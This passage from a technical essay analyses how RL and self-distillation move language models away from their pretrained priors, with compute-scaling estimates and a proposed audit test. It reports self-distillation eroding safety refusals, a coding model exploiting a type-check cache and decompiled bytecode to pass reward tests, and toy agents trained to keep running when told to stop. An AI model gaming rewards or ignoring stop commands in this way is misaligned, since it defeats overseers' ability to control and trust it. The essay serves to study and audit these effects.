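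Less artificial hints worked too. In one experiment, a second model played a friendly user who accepted refusals. In on-policy training, this user praised each answer, and compliance for Qwen3 14B rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In off-policy training, the user stated a preference for clear explanations before the model answered, and compliance reached as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem on their own, but it did occur when the researchers used answers from an already misaligned model to select harmless prompts for their predicted effect on harmful requests. This shows that such prompts exist, but gives little indication of how often an ordinary dataset would contain enough of them.

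The study covers models from two families, with up to 32 billion parameters. For each run, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest misalignment on validation questions, excluding models that no longer wrote coherent text. The figures are therefore close to the worst point of each run. Scores on school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the misalignment.

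### Collapse in agents

Repeated self-distillation can also destroy the ability it is supposed to improve. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, trained Qwen3 agents on text-based household tasks and a crafting game for three cycles. In each cycle, the agent attempted tasks and its starting checkpoint wrote a summary of every attempt. That checkpoint then acted as the teacher, with the summaries as hints. The updated student became the teacher for the next cycle. The table gives success rates without hints for the 8-billion-parameter model, on household tasks outside the training distribution:

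| Method | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on own successes | 57.0% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 57.0% | 66.1% | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Self-distillation (OEL) | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Both self-distillation methods gained most in the first cycle and ended below the untrained model. Fine-tuning on successes changed the agent less in every cycle, roughly as expected from the filtering arithmetic. But on the crafting game, it also ended about 5 points below its starting score.

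One cause seems to be that the teacher deteriorates. The loss trains the model only on prompts without the hint, but changes to the shared weights also affect how it uses the hint. In a version of OEL that distilled only the steps where the hint mattered most, Jin and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter agent the same hints after every cycle. Its success rate with those hints fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third, below the original model's 49.2%.

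ReSAIL adds a KL term that keeps the student's hinted behaviour close to the current teacher's, which raised success with hints to 70.3%. Success without hints was 67.2% with this term, 65.9% with an ordinary KL penalty on unhinted behaviour, and 45.6% with no penalty. The ordinary penalty preserved less of the ability to use hints. Both terms measure distance from the model at the start of the current cycle. They slow change within each cycle and keep the teacher competent, but like any penalty whose reference is reset, they don't keep the agent close to the original model.

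The gap between hinted and unhinted predictions also tended to shrink over the three cycles. This fits the last column of the earlier table, where the drift levels off, better than the column with a constant effect. But these are single training runs, and the measurement covers household tasks rather than safety behaviour.

A refreshed teacher does not always lead to collapse. In *LoOPSD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by running some of the student's layers twice, and rebuilt it from the updated student in each round. Accuracy mostly kept rising, and for Qwen3-4B on school mathematics it went from 75.0% to 84.4% after one round and 89.8% at the end. Each round drew on outside information, because they used labelled questions to choose the teacher and stopped training when no candidate teacher beat the student. In *Recurrent Self-Improvement*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026)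 worked with models that pass each token through the same layers several times, and distilled the last pass into an earlier one without any hint. On AIME 2024, a teacher refreshed at every step gave 71.7%, about 6 points more than a frozen one.

Neither of these teachers depended on a hint in the main experiments, which may be why they kept working. But both studies measured only ability, which the misaligned models also retained.

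### Style drift

A hint changes how the teacher writes as well as what it concludes. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's token probabilities with and without a correct solution in the prompt. The log-probability changed by an average of 0.263 nats on formatting and words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but by only 0.083 nats on numbers and mathematical symbols. A teacher that has seen the solution does not need to hesitate or explore, so it favours short, confident text, and the student copies this style without having the solution.

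Chen, Wang and Qu use this finding to explain why self-distillation often shortens responses or becomes unstable, and report that the basic recipe consistently fails on models that reason at length. It weakens habits such as checking and reconsidering. If each refresh of the teacher lowered the log-odds of "Wait" at some position by 0.263, ten refreshes would cut its probability there from 5% to about 0.4%. This would happen even though no reward favored it, and people reading the reasoning would see fewer signs of doubt.

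*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) limits the problem by capping how much any single token can contribute to the loss, but Pan and colleagues found that training could still become unstable. Their method also gives the teacher an incorrect solution, presented in the same way as the correct one, and subtracts its effect. This largely cancels the shift that any solution would cause, so what remains depends more on whether the solution is correct. They use the remainder only to scale GRPO's updates, so the verifier still determines whether a response becomes more or less likely. The method kept response length stable and improved accuracy.

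### Distillation in 2026 recipes

Frontier developers mostly use distillation to combine models or to repair them. They commonly train a specialist for each domain with RL and then distil all the specialists into one student. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 replaced a stage of mixed RL with this method. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists teaching a student that starts from a general fine-tuned model. The student's loss contains neither a reward nor a KL penalty towards a reference policy. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same idea with twelve specialists. One reason it gives for omitting the reward is that each specialist's distribution already reflects it.

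In these recipes, the penalties that limit the student's distance from the pretrained model are the ones in the specialists' own RL runs. If those runs had no penalty, distillation transfers the specialists' full drift to the student, even though the distillation stage's configuration file contains no reward to audit.

Other teams use earlier checkpoints as teachers. The survey of distillation methods calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) went through several RL stages in sequence, and later stages weakened skills from earlier ones. The final stage therefore distils from the last checkpoints of the preceding stages, on prompts from those stages' training sets. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the checkpoint from its own pipeline that scored best in each benchmark category to rebalance abilities that had drifted during RL. Maginative's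 *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that Thinking Machines used the method on a smaller scale to restore instruction following that a model had lost while learning from internal documents.

This kind of distillation can move a model back towards an earlier checkpoint. If RL has taught the agent to carry on 99.6% of the time, exact distillation from the original checkpoint returns it to stopping 98% of the time, and the KL from that checkpoint on that prompt falls to zero. It would also erase anything useful that RL had taught the model on that prompt, so developers choose a different teacher for each kind of prompt. Distillation restores earlier behaviour only on the prompts it covers and on others affected through shared weights. GLM-5's teachers have themselves been through fine-tuning and RL, so distilling from them moves the model towards an earlier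 stage of post-training, not towards the pretrained prior.

Repairs can be partial even on measured skills. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learned from a series of teachers, one domain at a time. Its score on one reasoning benchmark fell from 43.2 to 30.6 during the coding stage, and a final recovery stage raised it to 41.3. The recovery stage made almost no difference on another benchmark. Training the student partly towards its own previous version during each stage gave a higher average score.

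Liang and colleagues add a pull toward the student's starting point during distillation. They use a frozen copy of that starting point as an extra teacher on problems the student could already solve. They compare this to a KL penalty, and its strength depends on the weight given to the frozen teacher. If an original model and a specialist score the same prompts, the best student averages their log-odds according to their weights. With equal weights, if the original stops 98% of the time and the specialist continues 99.6% of the time, the student continues about 69% of the time. If the original has only one seventh of the weight, the student continues about 98% of the time. In *Branch and Consolidate*, the frozen teacher and the specialists have different prompts, so the student doesn't average their log-odds directly. The frozen teacher's parameters are also the average of the student's and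 the specialists', so it anchors the student to a model that has already moved away from the original.

### Distance without retargeting

Self-distillation with a meaningless cue can change a policy substantially without making it easier for a developer to steer. The cues "Excellent" and "I like Owls" are unrelated to each other and to harmful requests, yet both led to more compliance. No reward had ranked compliance above refusal, so developers had no reward to adjust. The control cue led to a different result, so the hint's text has some influence, but getting the same result from two unrelated hints suggests that the models' existing tendencies determined much of the outcome.

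A loop that always ends in compliance trivially meets Turner and Tadepalli's definition, as does the rule that always picks the cherry. An auditor who finds such a loop has found a safety problem, but not evidence that rewards control the outcome.

The other loops differ in how much a change of reward would alter their results. Fine-tuning on correct answers responds to a new verifier if it rejects answers the old one accepted. Otherwise, it preserves the prior's odds, except for sampling drift. Self-play responds more strongly because new tasks keep distinguishing between strategies that earlier tasks did not. When the signal is the model's own majority vote, there is no outside reward to change. With a separate teacher, the student is as retargetable as the process that trained the teacher, provided the student can match the teacher closely. The auditor therefore has to ask what the whole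 pipeline, including the specialists' RL runs, would have produced from a different reward.

Drift still matters for later RL because it changes the starting odds. If we treat SORRY-Bench as a single prompt, a rise in compliance from 31% to 97% moves the log-odds by 4.3 nats, taking the model from favouring refusal to favouring compliance by 3.5 nats. With a KL penalty measured from the drifted checkpoint at β = 0.3, a reward of 1 for refusing would move the log-odds back by only 3.3 nats, so the model would still slightly favour complying.

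## Raising the RL compute budget

The calculations so far treated the length of the RL run as fixed. Developers have been rapidly lengthening their runs, and when the KL penalty is weak or absent, the policy may stop moving mainly because the run ends.

### What developers disclose and what others infer

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports one of the clearer figures, a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. This budget covers more than RL on the released model, because DeepSeek also used RL to train specialist models in six domains, which then generated training data. The figure also measures cost rather than computation, and the share of computation is probably smaller because RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis by Denain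 and Wu (2026), assumes that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 25% and 12.5%, spending a tenth as much on RL as on pretraining would pay for only a twentieth as many operations.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports a much larger share for Composer 2.5, a model it built on Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". If the other 15% is Moonshot's part, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot. But the additional training includes continued pretraining (next-token prediction on more data), so RL's own share must be below 85%, and Cursor does not say by how much. For the earlier Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Plushcap's summary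 of the company's announcement. The agency Digital Applied adds that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its best-known RL charts, so outsiders have to infer how much compute it used. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord infers from one of these charts that the reasoning model o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor o1. Ord also cites a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggested that RL compute had matched pretraining compute. At that time Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached this point but were close.

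Other inferences are more indirect. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which would make post-training the source of the gains. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that total training compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is compatible with that report. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress on a combined benchmark index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic began large-scale RL later, but a change in benchmark scores could have many causes.

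### Where the compute goes

A larger budget need not mean a policy that has moved further. For a model with $N$ active parameters, generating a token takes about $2N$ operations and training on it about $6N$. A run with one training pass over each response therefore costs roughly

$$C\approx 8N\times S\times P\times G\times L,$$

where $S$ is the number of steps, $P$ the prompts per step, $G$ the responses per prompt and $L$ the tokens per response. Developers can multiply $C$ by ten through any of these factors, with different results:

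| What grows tenfold | Number of updates | Effect on the policy's distance from its start |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Tenfold | Can keep growing while any reward gap remains |
| Prompts per step | Unchanged | Less random drift, but rare behaviour turns up sooner |
| Responses per prompt | Unchanged | The same, and hard prompts start to give a signal |
| Tokens per response | Unchanged | More decisions over which KL can add up |
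| Model size | Unchanged | No direct effect |
| Experiments and discarded runs | None in the released model | No direct effect |

Steps matter most. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change in the weights. If the reward pushes the weights in a constant direction, ten times as many steps move them ten times as far, for 100 times the KL. If sampling noise pushes them at random, they typically move only $\sqrt{10}$ times as far, for ten times the KL. Taking ten times as many responses in each step instead cuts the noise's contribution to about a tenth and leaves the constant push alone. (This is for plain gradient steps at a fixed learning rate. Adam rescales its steps, and developers who enlarge the batch often raise the learning rate too.)

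Larger batches can still lead the policy to new behaviour, because they sample rarer responses. With ten times as many prompts per step as DAPO uses, a one-in-a-million response appears about once every 12 steps instead of once every 120. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, increasing the group size from 16 to 160 responses raises the chance of sampling at least one success from 15% to 80%.

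Longer responses use more compute without adding updates. If response length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute produces only ten times as many updates. GPU-hours would then overstate how much more training the policy has had.

In RL, an environment is a task together with whatever runs and scores it. The formula doesn't include the number of environments, because a developer can spread the same steps over one environment or a thousand. But the variety of environments determines which outcomes receive different rewards. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents, and Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent first deletes a feature from a working codebase. The model then has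 to rebuild it, and the codebase's tests provide the reward.

Each new kind of task can also bring a new flaw for the policy to exploit. Cursor reports that the model found a leftover type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Both exploits take skill, and the starting model may have attempted them very rarely. Spreading the training steps over more environments doesn't necessarily weaken such habits, because if a trick works in many environments, training reinforces it in all of them.

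Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest included experiments and discarded runs. A company's total spending on RL research is therefore a poor guide to how long any one policy trained. An auditor should ask for the number of updates, the learning rate and the batch size, and treat GPU-hours as background information.

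### How distance grows with a longer run

With a fixed reference and a meaningful β, more compute brings the policy closer to the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, but not past it. In the earlier example with β = 0.5 and a reward for carrying on, the agent still stops 92% of the time when told to, however long the run lasts. If the reference were reset every 400 steps and each round reached its optimum, then by step 2,000 the agent would almost never stop when told to.

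A very small β behaves more like no penalty. At β = 0.001, the 1/β ceiling is 1,000 nats. A run that moves the policy 5 nats per thousand steps would need 200,000 steps to reach that ceiling, about 20 times the length of R1-Zero's run. In such a run, the compute budget limits how far the policy moves, and β hardly matters. Stopping early then serves as a kind of anchor, although nobody chose it for that reason and it disappears when the next model gets a larger budget.

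Cursor also runs RL on users' real interactions with Composer, a process with no natural last step, and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day. If each checkpoint continues from the one before, small daily changes can add up as they do over rounds with resets. Developers would need to repeat an audit of one day's checkpoint on later ones, or at least keep measuring KL from a fixed checkpoint.

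Distance can also level off by itself, because a reward that no longer distinguishes between responses no longer pushes. With 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures:

| Success rate on a prompt | Groups of 16 that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

The earlier GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, whose KL rose and then fluctuated without any penalty, may be an example of this. It lasted about a million episodes, or around 120 steps at DAPO's batch size, so we can infer little from it about a run of thousands of steps.

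Under standard GRPO, a secondary reward term that the developers meant as a tie-breaker can drive the updates at full strength once accuracy has saturated. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are correct, and half of them earn an extra 0.01 for being short. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is now 0.005. The short responses therefore get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as if half the responses had been right and half wrong. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which adds a length penalty and a reward for language consistency to its outcome reward, only subtracts the mean, so the advantages in this example would be ±0.005.

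Developers also try to prevent saturation, since it wastes compute. Cursor says Composer starts solving most of its training problems during RL, so the company selects and creates harder ones as the run goes on. Harder tasks restore the training signal, and chess experiments suggest that they also change the policy differently than easier ones do.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because they could control everything the model had seen and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of possible continuations, and then ran GRPO on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The main runs lasted between 1,000 and 5,000 steps. To see what RL had done, they compared each model's probabilities for the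 legal moves before and after. If RL only sharpens the earlier policy, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

for some $\alpha>1$, where $s$ is the position, $a$ the move and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the fine-tuned policy.

Sharpening preserves the ranking of the options. With $\alpha=2$, the agent that stops 98% of the time would stop 99.98% of the time, whichever outcome earned the reward. Training that only sharpened would never change which option the model prefers, however long it ran. In the chess models, the fitted $\alpha$ rose as RL continued, but the formula fitted only moderately well, and $\alpha$ varied a great deal between positions.

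Puzzle difficulty explains part of the variation. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured. Hard tasks keep a long run from saturating, but they are also where RL reorders the prior's preferences, with both good and bad results. It is unknown whether the same holds for a large language model that acts through tools. These models reason only in chess moves, and Shen and colleagues measured the shift from the fine-tuned policy over the first 750 steps.

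### The dispute over returns

How far RL budgets will keep growing depends partly on what they buy. Published curves for RL tend to bend. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fit performance $R$ after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $R_0$ is the score before RL, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which half the gain has arrived and $B$ sets the steepness. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80% and $B=1$. It has 50% at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, 75% at ten times that compute and 79% at a hundred times. The difficulty is that the early part of such a curve reveals little about its ceiling. Shen and colleagues found that most of their own runs were too short to estimate it, so they fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute instead.

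Ord's argument that RL scales poorly rests on straight lines of this kind. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam, one against RL compute and one against inference compute, which the model uses when answering. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% in the RL chart and from about 20% to 80% in the inference chart. Ord concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so 10,000 times the RL compute matches 100 times the inference compute. A later chart for o3 roughly agrees with this conclusion, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

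The figure of 10,000 is uncertain even if one accepts the charts. Extending the first chart's RL trend in percentage points gives about 4,300, and extending it in log-odds, which suits an S-shaped curve better, gives about 11,000. Ord's conclusion about cost holds with either number. When RL was tiny, scaling it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute added only 9% to the total. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. By Ord's estimate, RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training, but another millionfold increase would raise the cost far more.

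Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain from RL comes from letting models use longer outputs productively, but doubts Ord's estimate of the returns because the charts behind it have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Algorithms also improve. In the scaling study above, a better recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though with far less compute than o1 or o3. This second objection is stronger, because doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, which reduces Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI also expects that better and more varied tasks have steepened the curve since o3.

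RL's low information yield, a common explanation for poor returns, would flatten the curve's slope only if the yield fell further during training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information to learn from as an hour of pretraining. A constant handicap would shift the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The handicap could grow if responses lengthen during training, since each reward then requires more tokens, and controlling their length should recover some of the loss.

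The chess experiments suggest that the best share of compute for RL grows with the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%. Starting RL from a weak pretrained model was not worthwhile, and models pretrained on more data improved faster once RL began. Shen and colleagues saw similar relationships between pretraining and RL gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. But when each model had 16 attempts per chess puzzle, extra RL barely helped the larger models, and further pretraining often helped more.

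None of these curves measures distance from the prior. With a shallow curve, a developer needs many updates to gain a few points, and those updates move the policy whether or not the score rises. If Ord is right, a developer who continues with RL gets more drift per benchmark point than they would on a steeper curve, while one who uses the compute for inference instead leaves the weights unchanged.

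Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they used on any one task in training. Their behaviour on these longer runs depends on habits learned on shorter ones, since RL never rewarded outcomes at that length. Testing an agent only at the lengths used in RL would not show how it behaves on longer runs.

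### Drift in the language of reasoning

Readers without access to checkpoints or probabilities can still see one kind of movement away from the pretrained model in the words a model uses when it reasons. Accuracy rewards do not require readable text. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero mixed languages within a single chain of reasoning, so it gave R1 an extra reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. In 2025, evaluators at Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, reported that o3's reasoning used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways that were hard to interpret.

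Odd words can spread without being useful. A reward for a whole response reinforces every token in it, including those that made no difference. Cursor's agents produce rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the company says the final reward is a noisy signal of where something went wrong. A useless word gains nothing on average, but over a long training run it can become common by chance, and then it appears in more of the successful responses. The odd vocabulary may instead help the model in a way readers don't understand. Looking at the words alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but replacing them with plain synonyms and measuring accuracy would help.

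Sceptics answer that even heavily trained models reason in recognisably human language, mostly English, although an outcome reward doesn't require it. A policy no longer constrained by its prior could write in strings of symbols that mean nothing to a person. The arithmetic supports the sceptics on this point. If a model wrote in a private code whose tokens each had one chance in 100,000 under the starting model, the KL would be 11.5 nats per token. In the mathematics runs by Jiao and colleagues, the trained model's reasoning had a cross-entropy of about 0.13 nats per token under the starting model, and the KL cannot exceed that. Those runs were short, but their figure is far below 11.5.

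Readable reasoning is weak evidence that the prior still determines which outcome the policy brings about. At 0.13 nats per token, a 1,000-token response could have shifted by up to 130 nats. A shift of only 4.6 nats is enough to switch the agent from always stopping to always carrying on, and it can still write good English.

Strange wording is more useful as a warning, because readers notice it early. If a word that the starting model used once in 100,000 tokens now appears once in 500, the change adds less than 0.01 nats per token to the KL divergence from that model. That would hardly show in a training log, but anyone who reads a few pages of reasoning will notice the word.

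Developers can also suppress language mixing, a visible symptom of drift. A language-consistency reward like the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* rewards the policy for keeping its text in one language, so the text no longer shows how far the rest of the policy has moved. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gets a similar benefit from top-p sampling, which draws each token only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and from applying the same restriction when it computes the updates. A token outside the set never appears in a response, so RL cannot reinforce it there. This restrains the policy without a KL penalty, but the set comes from the latest sampling policy and changes with it, much like a reference that resets with every batch. When a recipe includes either method, an auditor should score the reasoning under the original checkpoint instead of relying on how natural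 it sounds.

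## Testing whether reward can redirect trained behaviour

The direct way to test whether a different reward would have led a policy to different behaviour is to change the reward and train again. A rising KL or an odd vocabulary shows only that the policy has changed.

### The direct test

The definition of retargetability translates into an experiment:

1. Fix a starting checkpoint, a set of prompts and two sets of outcomes, A and B, that a program can tell apart.
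2. Write a reward function and rearrange it, so that the same numbers go to different outcomes.
3. Train a run on each rearranged reward, leave the rest of the recipe unchanged, and repeat with several random seeds.
4. Sample responses from each final policy and compare how often they fall in A and in B.
5. Count the rewards for which B is more common, then repeat everything with a different β, reset schedule or run length.

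For the agent told to stop, A contains stopping and B contains the two ways of carrying on, B1 and B2. Rewarding one outcome with 1 and the others with 0 gives three reward functions to test. Testing each with five seeds and four settings of the recipe takes 60 runs, which is feasible for a small model. Varying run length takes less compute than varying β, because checkpoints from a long run can stand in for shorter runs unless the learning rate schedule depends on the planned length.

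The closed-form optimum predicts what the test would find for this agent. The last two rows show processes that ignore the reward:

| Process | Rewards that lead to carrying on (of 3) | Average probability of the rewarded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, fixed reference | 0 | 0.38 |
| β = 0.3, fixed reference | 0 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.2, fixed reference | 2 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.5, three rounds with resets | 2 | 0.87 |
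| Always stops | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always chooses B1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The last column is the probability of the outcome that earned the 1, averaged over the three rewards. A process unaffected by the reward scores exactly one third, because the three outcomes' probabilities add up to 1. The process that always chooses B1 has the highest count in the table, but changing the reward would not affect it. Drift that no reward selected for, such as the loss of refusals in self-distillation, could produce a row like this.

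I would call it growth in retargetability only if both columns rise as developers loosen the anchor. The average also gives an earlier warning, since it rises between β = 0.5 and β = 0.3 while the count stays at zero.

With more than two sets of outcomes, the counts can even run in a circle. Suppose three rewards give outcomes X, Y and Z these probabilities:

| Reward | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
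| First | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| Second | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| Third | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

X beats Y under two of the three rewards, Y beats Z under two, and Z beats X under two. The average probabilities don't form a cycle like this.

### What could spoil the test

A run can fail to reach B because the penalty outweighed the reward, or because the run never sampled a rewarded response. Lowering β helps only in the first case, so the log should record how many rewarded responses each run produced.

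The learning rate matters too. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, the verifier accepted the same mistake on all 64 problems. Training at either of two learning rates, one three times the other, brought the verifier's reward close to its maximum. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by an average of 3 percentage points at the lower rate and 60 at the higher rate, where it rose in all ten repeats. With only one run per reward, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of the optimiser for an effect of the reward.

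Li and colleagues also compare A with B separately on each prompt, because B's share of the pooled responses can rise even when its share on each prompt stays the same. Suppose that on one prompt 80% of responses fall in A or B, and 5% of those are in B. On another, only 10% fall in either set, but half of those are in B. Pooled over both prompts, B's share is 10%. If training makes every response fall in A or B without changing the proportions on either prompt, the pooled share rises to about 28%.

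The result can reverse depending on which outcomes the rewards attach to. Turner and Tadepalli describe a game character who dies unless the first move is down a ladder. If rewards attach to the first move, most rearrangements of the rewards favour one of the four other moves, all of which are fatal. If rewards attach to where the character ends up, most rearrangements favour the ladder, because survival makes many more endings possible. For a language agent, the rewards should therefore attach to the final state of the task, such as whether a process is still running, and not to the wording of the first reply.

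No published study appears to have run the full test on a language model, with both rearranged rewards and a varying anchor. Li and colleagues did something similar with a tiny network whose outcomes were two-digit numbers, changing only which wrong answers the verifier accepted. They got the same pattern when they shuffled which problems shared a mistake.

### The argument from *Montezuma's Revenge*

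Turner and Tadepalli expect better RL to be more retargetable because it explores more. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player crosses a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The agent's reward depends on the items it holds at the end of an episode, and rearranging the reward changes how much each item is worth. They ask whether the trained agent leaves the first room.

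DQN, an early deep RL algorithm, never learns to leave the first room. Nothing outside that room can therefore affect its training, so no rearrangement of rewards gets the agent out. Another algorithm might also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If its agent stays in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would send the agent after the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, can probably reach still more combinations of items.

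Turner and Tadepalli prove only part of this argument. They prove the general theorem, and that an agent which always reaches the highest-reward screen after 1,000 steps is retargetable from staying to leaving. For that agent, the number of permutations is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Their claim about Go-Explore is a plausible judgement, and they label as speculation the general trend that more impressive algorithms are more retargetable. Their suggestion that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals is also speculation.

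A simple learner chooses among five first moves, usually taking the one with the best reward so far but picking at random on a fraction ε of trials. With ε = 0.1, it tries any given move on at least 2% of trials, so the chance that it has never tried that move is at most 13% after 100 trials and 0.004% after 500. After enough trials it has nearly always identified the best move, and rearranging the rewards changes its choice accordingly.

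A language model doesn't explore this evenly, so the argument applies to a looser anchor only where loosening it makes new outcomes likely enough to be sampled.

Turner and Tadepalli also exclude rewards that value every item equally. They say the algorithm's inductive bias would then keep the agent in the first room. Verifiers that give every accepted response the same reward routinely create such ties.

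Recent work on language models also emphasises the start of training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* argues that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this argument to motivations, which it defines as high-level features that shape behaviour in many environments. It reasons that a reward can evaluate only the motivations that come up during exploration. Reward may therefore redirect trained behaviour in one checkpoint but not in another, even with the same RL recipe.

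### Random and wrong rewards

If the reward is responsible for an improvement, replacing it with noise should remove the improvement. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The difference $a-b$, called Youden's index, determines how strongly the reward pushes the model towards right answers on average, or away from them if the index is negative. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones gives 70% of the push of a perfect verifier. Li and colleagues cite one study in which noise of up to 20% changed the validation reward by less than a point. In another study they cite, noise changed how long training took but not its final result, provided the index stayed positive.

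Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards don't depend on the model's answer, so on average they should not have improved it. The score rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched wrong labels, and by 29.1 with correct labels. The same spurious rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

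The Qwen model already liked to reason by writing code that it could not run, and this habit grew from 65% of responses to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clip. With ε = 0.2, the clip stops an increase once a token exceeds 1.2 times its old probability. A token that starts at 90% can never get there, because that would be 108%. It can fall below 72%, however, and there the clip stops further decreases. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the clip trims only the downward pushes, so on average a likely token becomes likelier. (With one gradient step per batch, the clip never operates and this bias disappears.)

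On this one habit, training resembled the stubborn rule, because the model wrote more code whether developers rewarded right answers, wrong answers or nothing in particular. This is good evidence that the prior can outweigh the reward in a run with no strong KL penalty. It is weaker evidence about retargetability in general, because we cannot tell from a benchmark score which answers the model gave on the training questions, where the wrong labels could have had more effect. Before crediting a reward with a change in behaviour, an auditor can therefore ask for an inexpensive control, one more run in which the developers shuffle the rewards among the responses.

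### Models that follow the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a trained model believed about its rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to distinguish from a well-intentioned one because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

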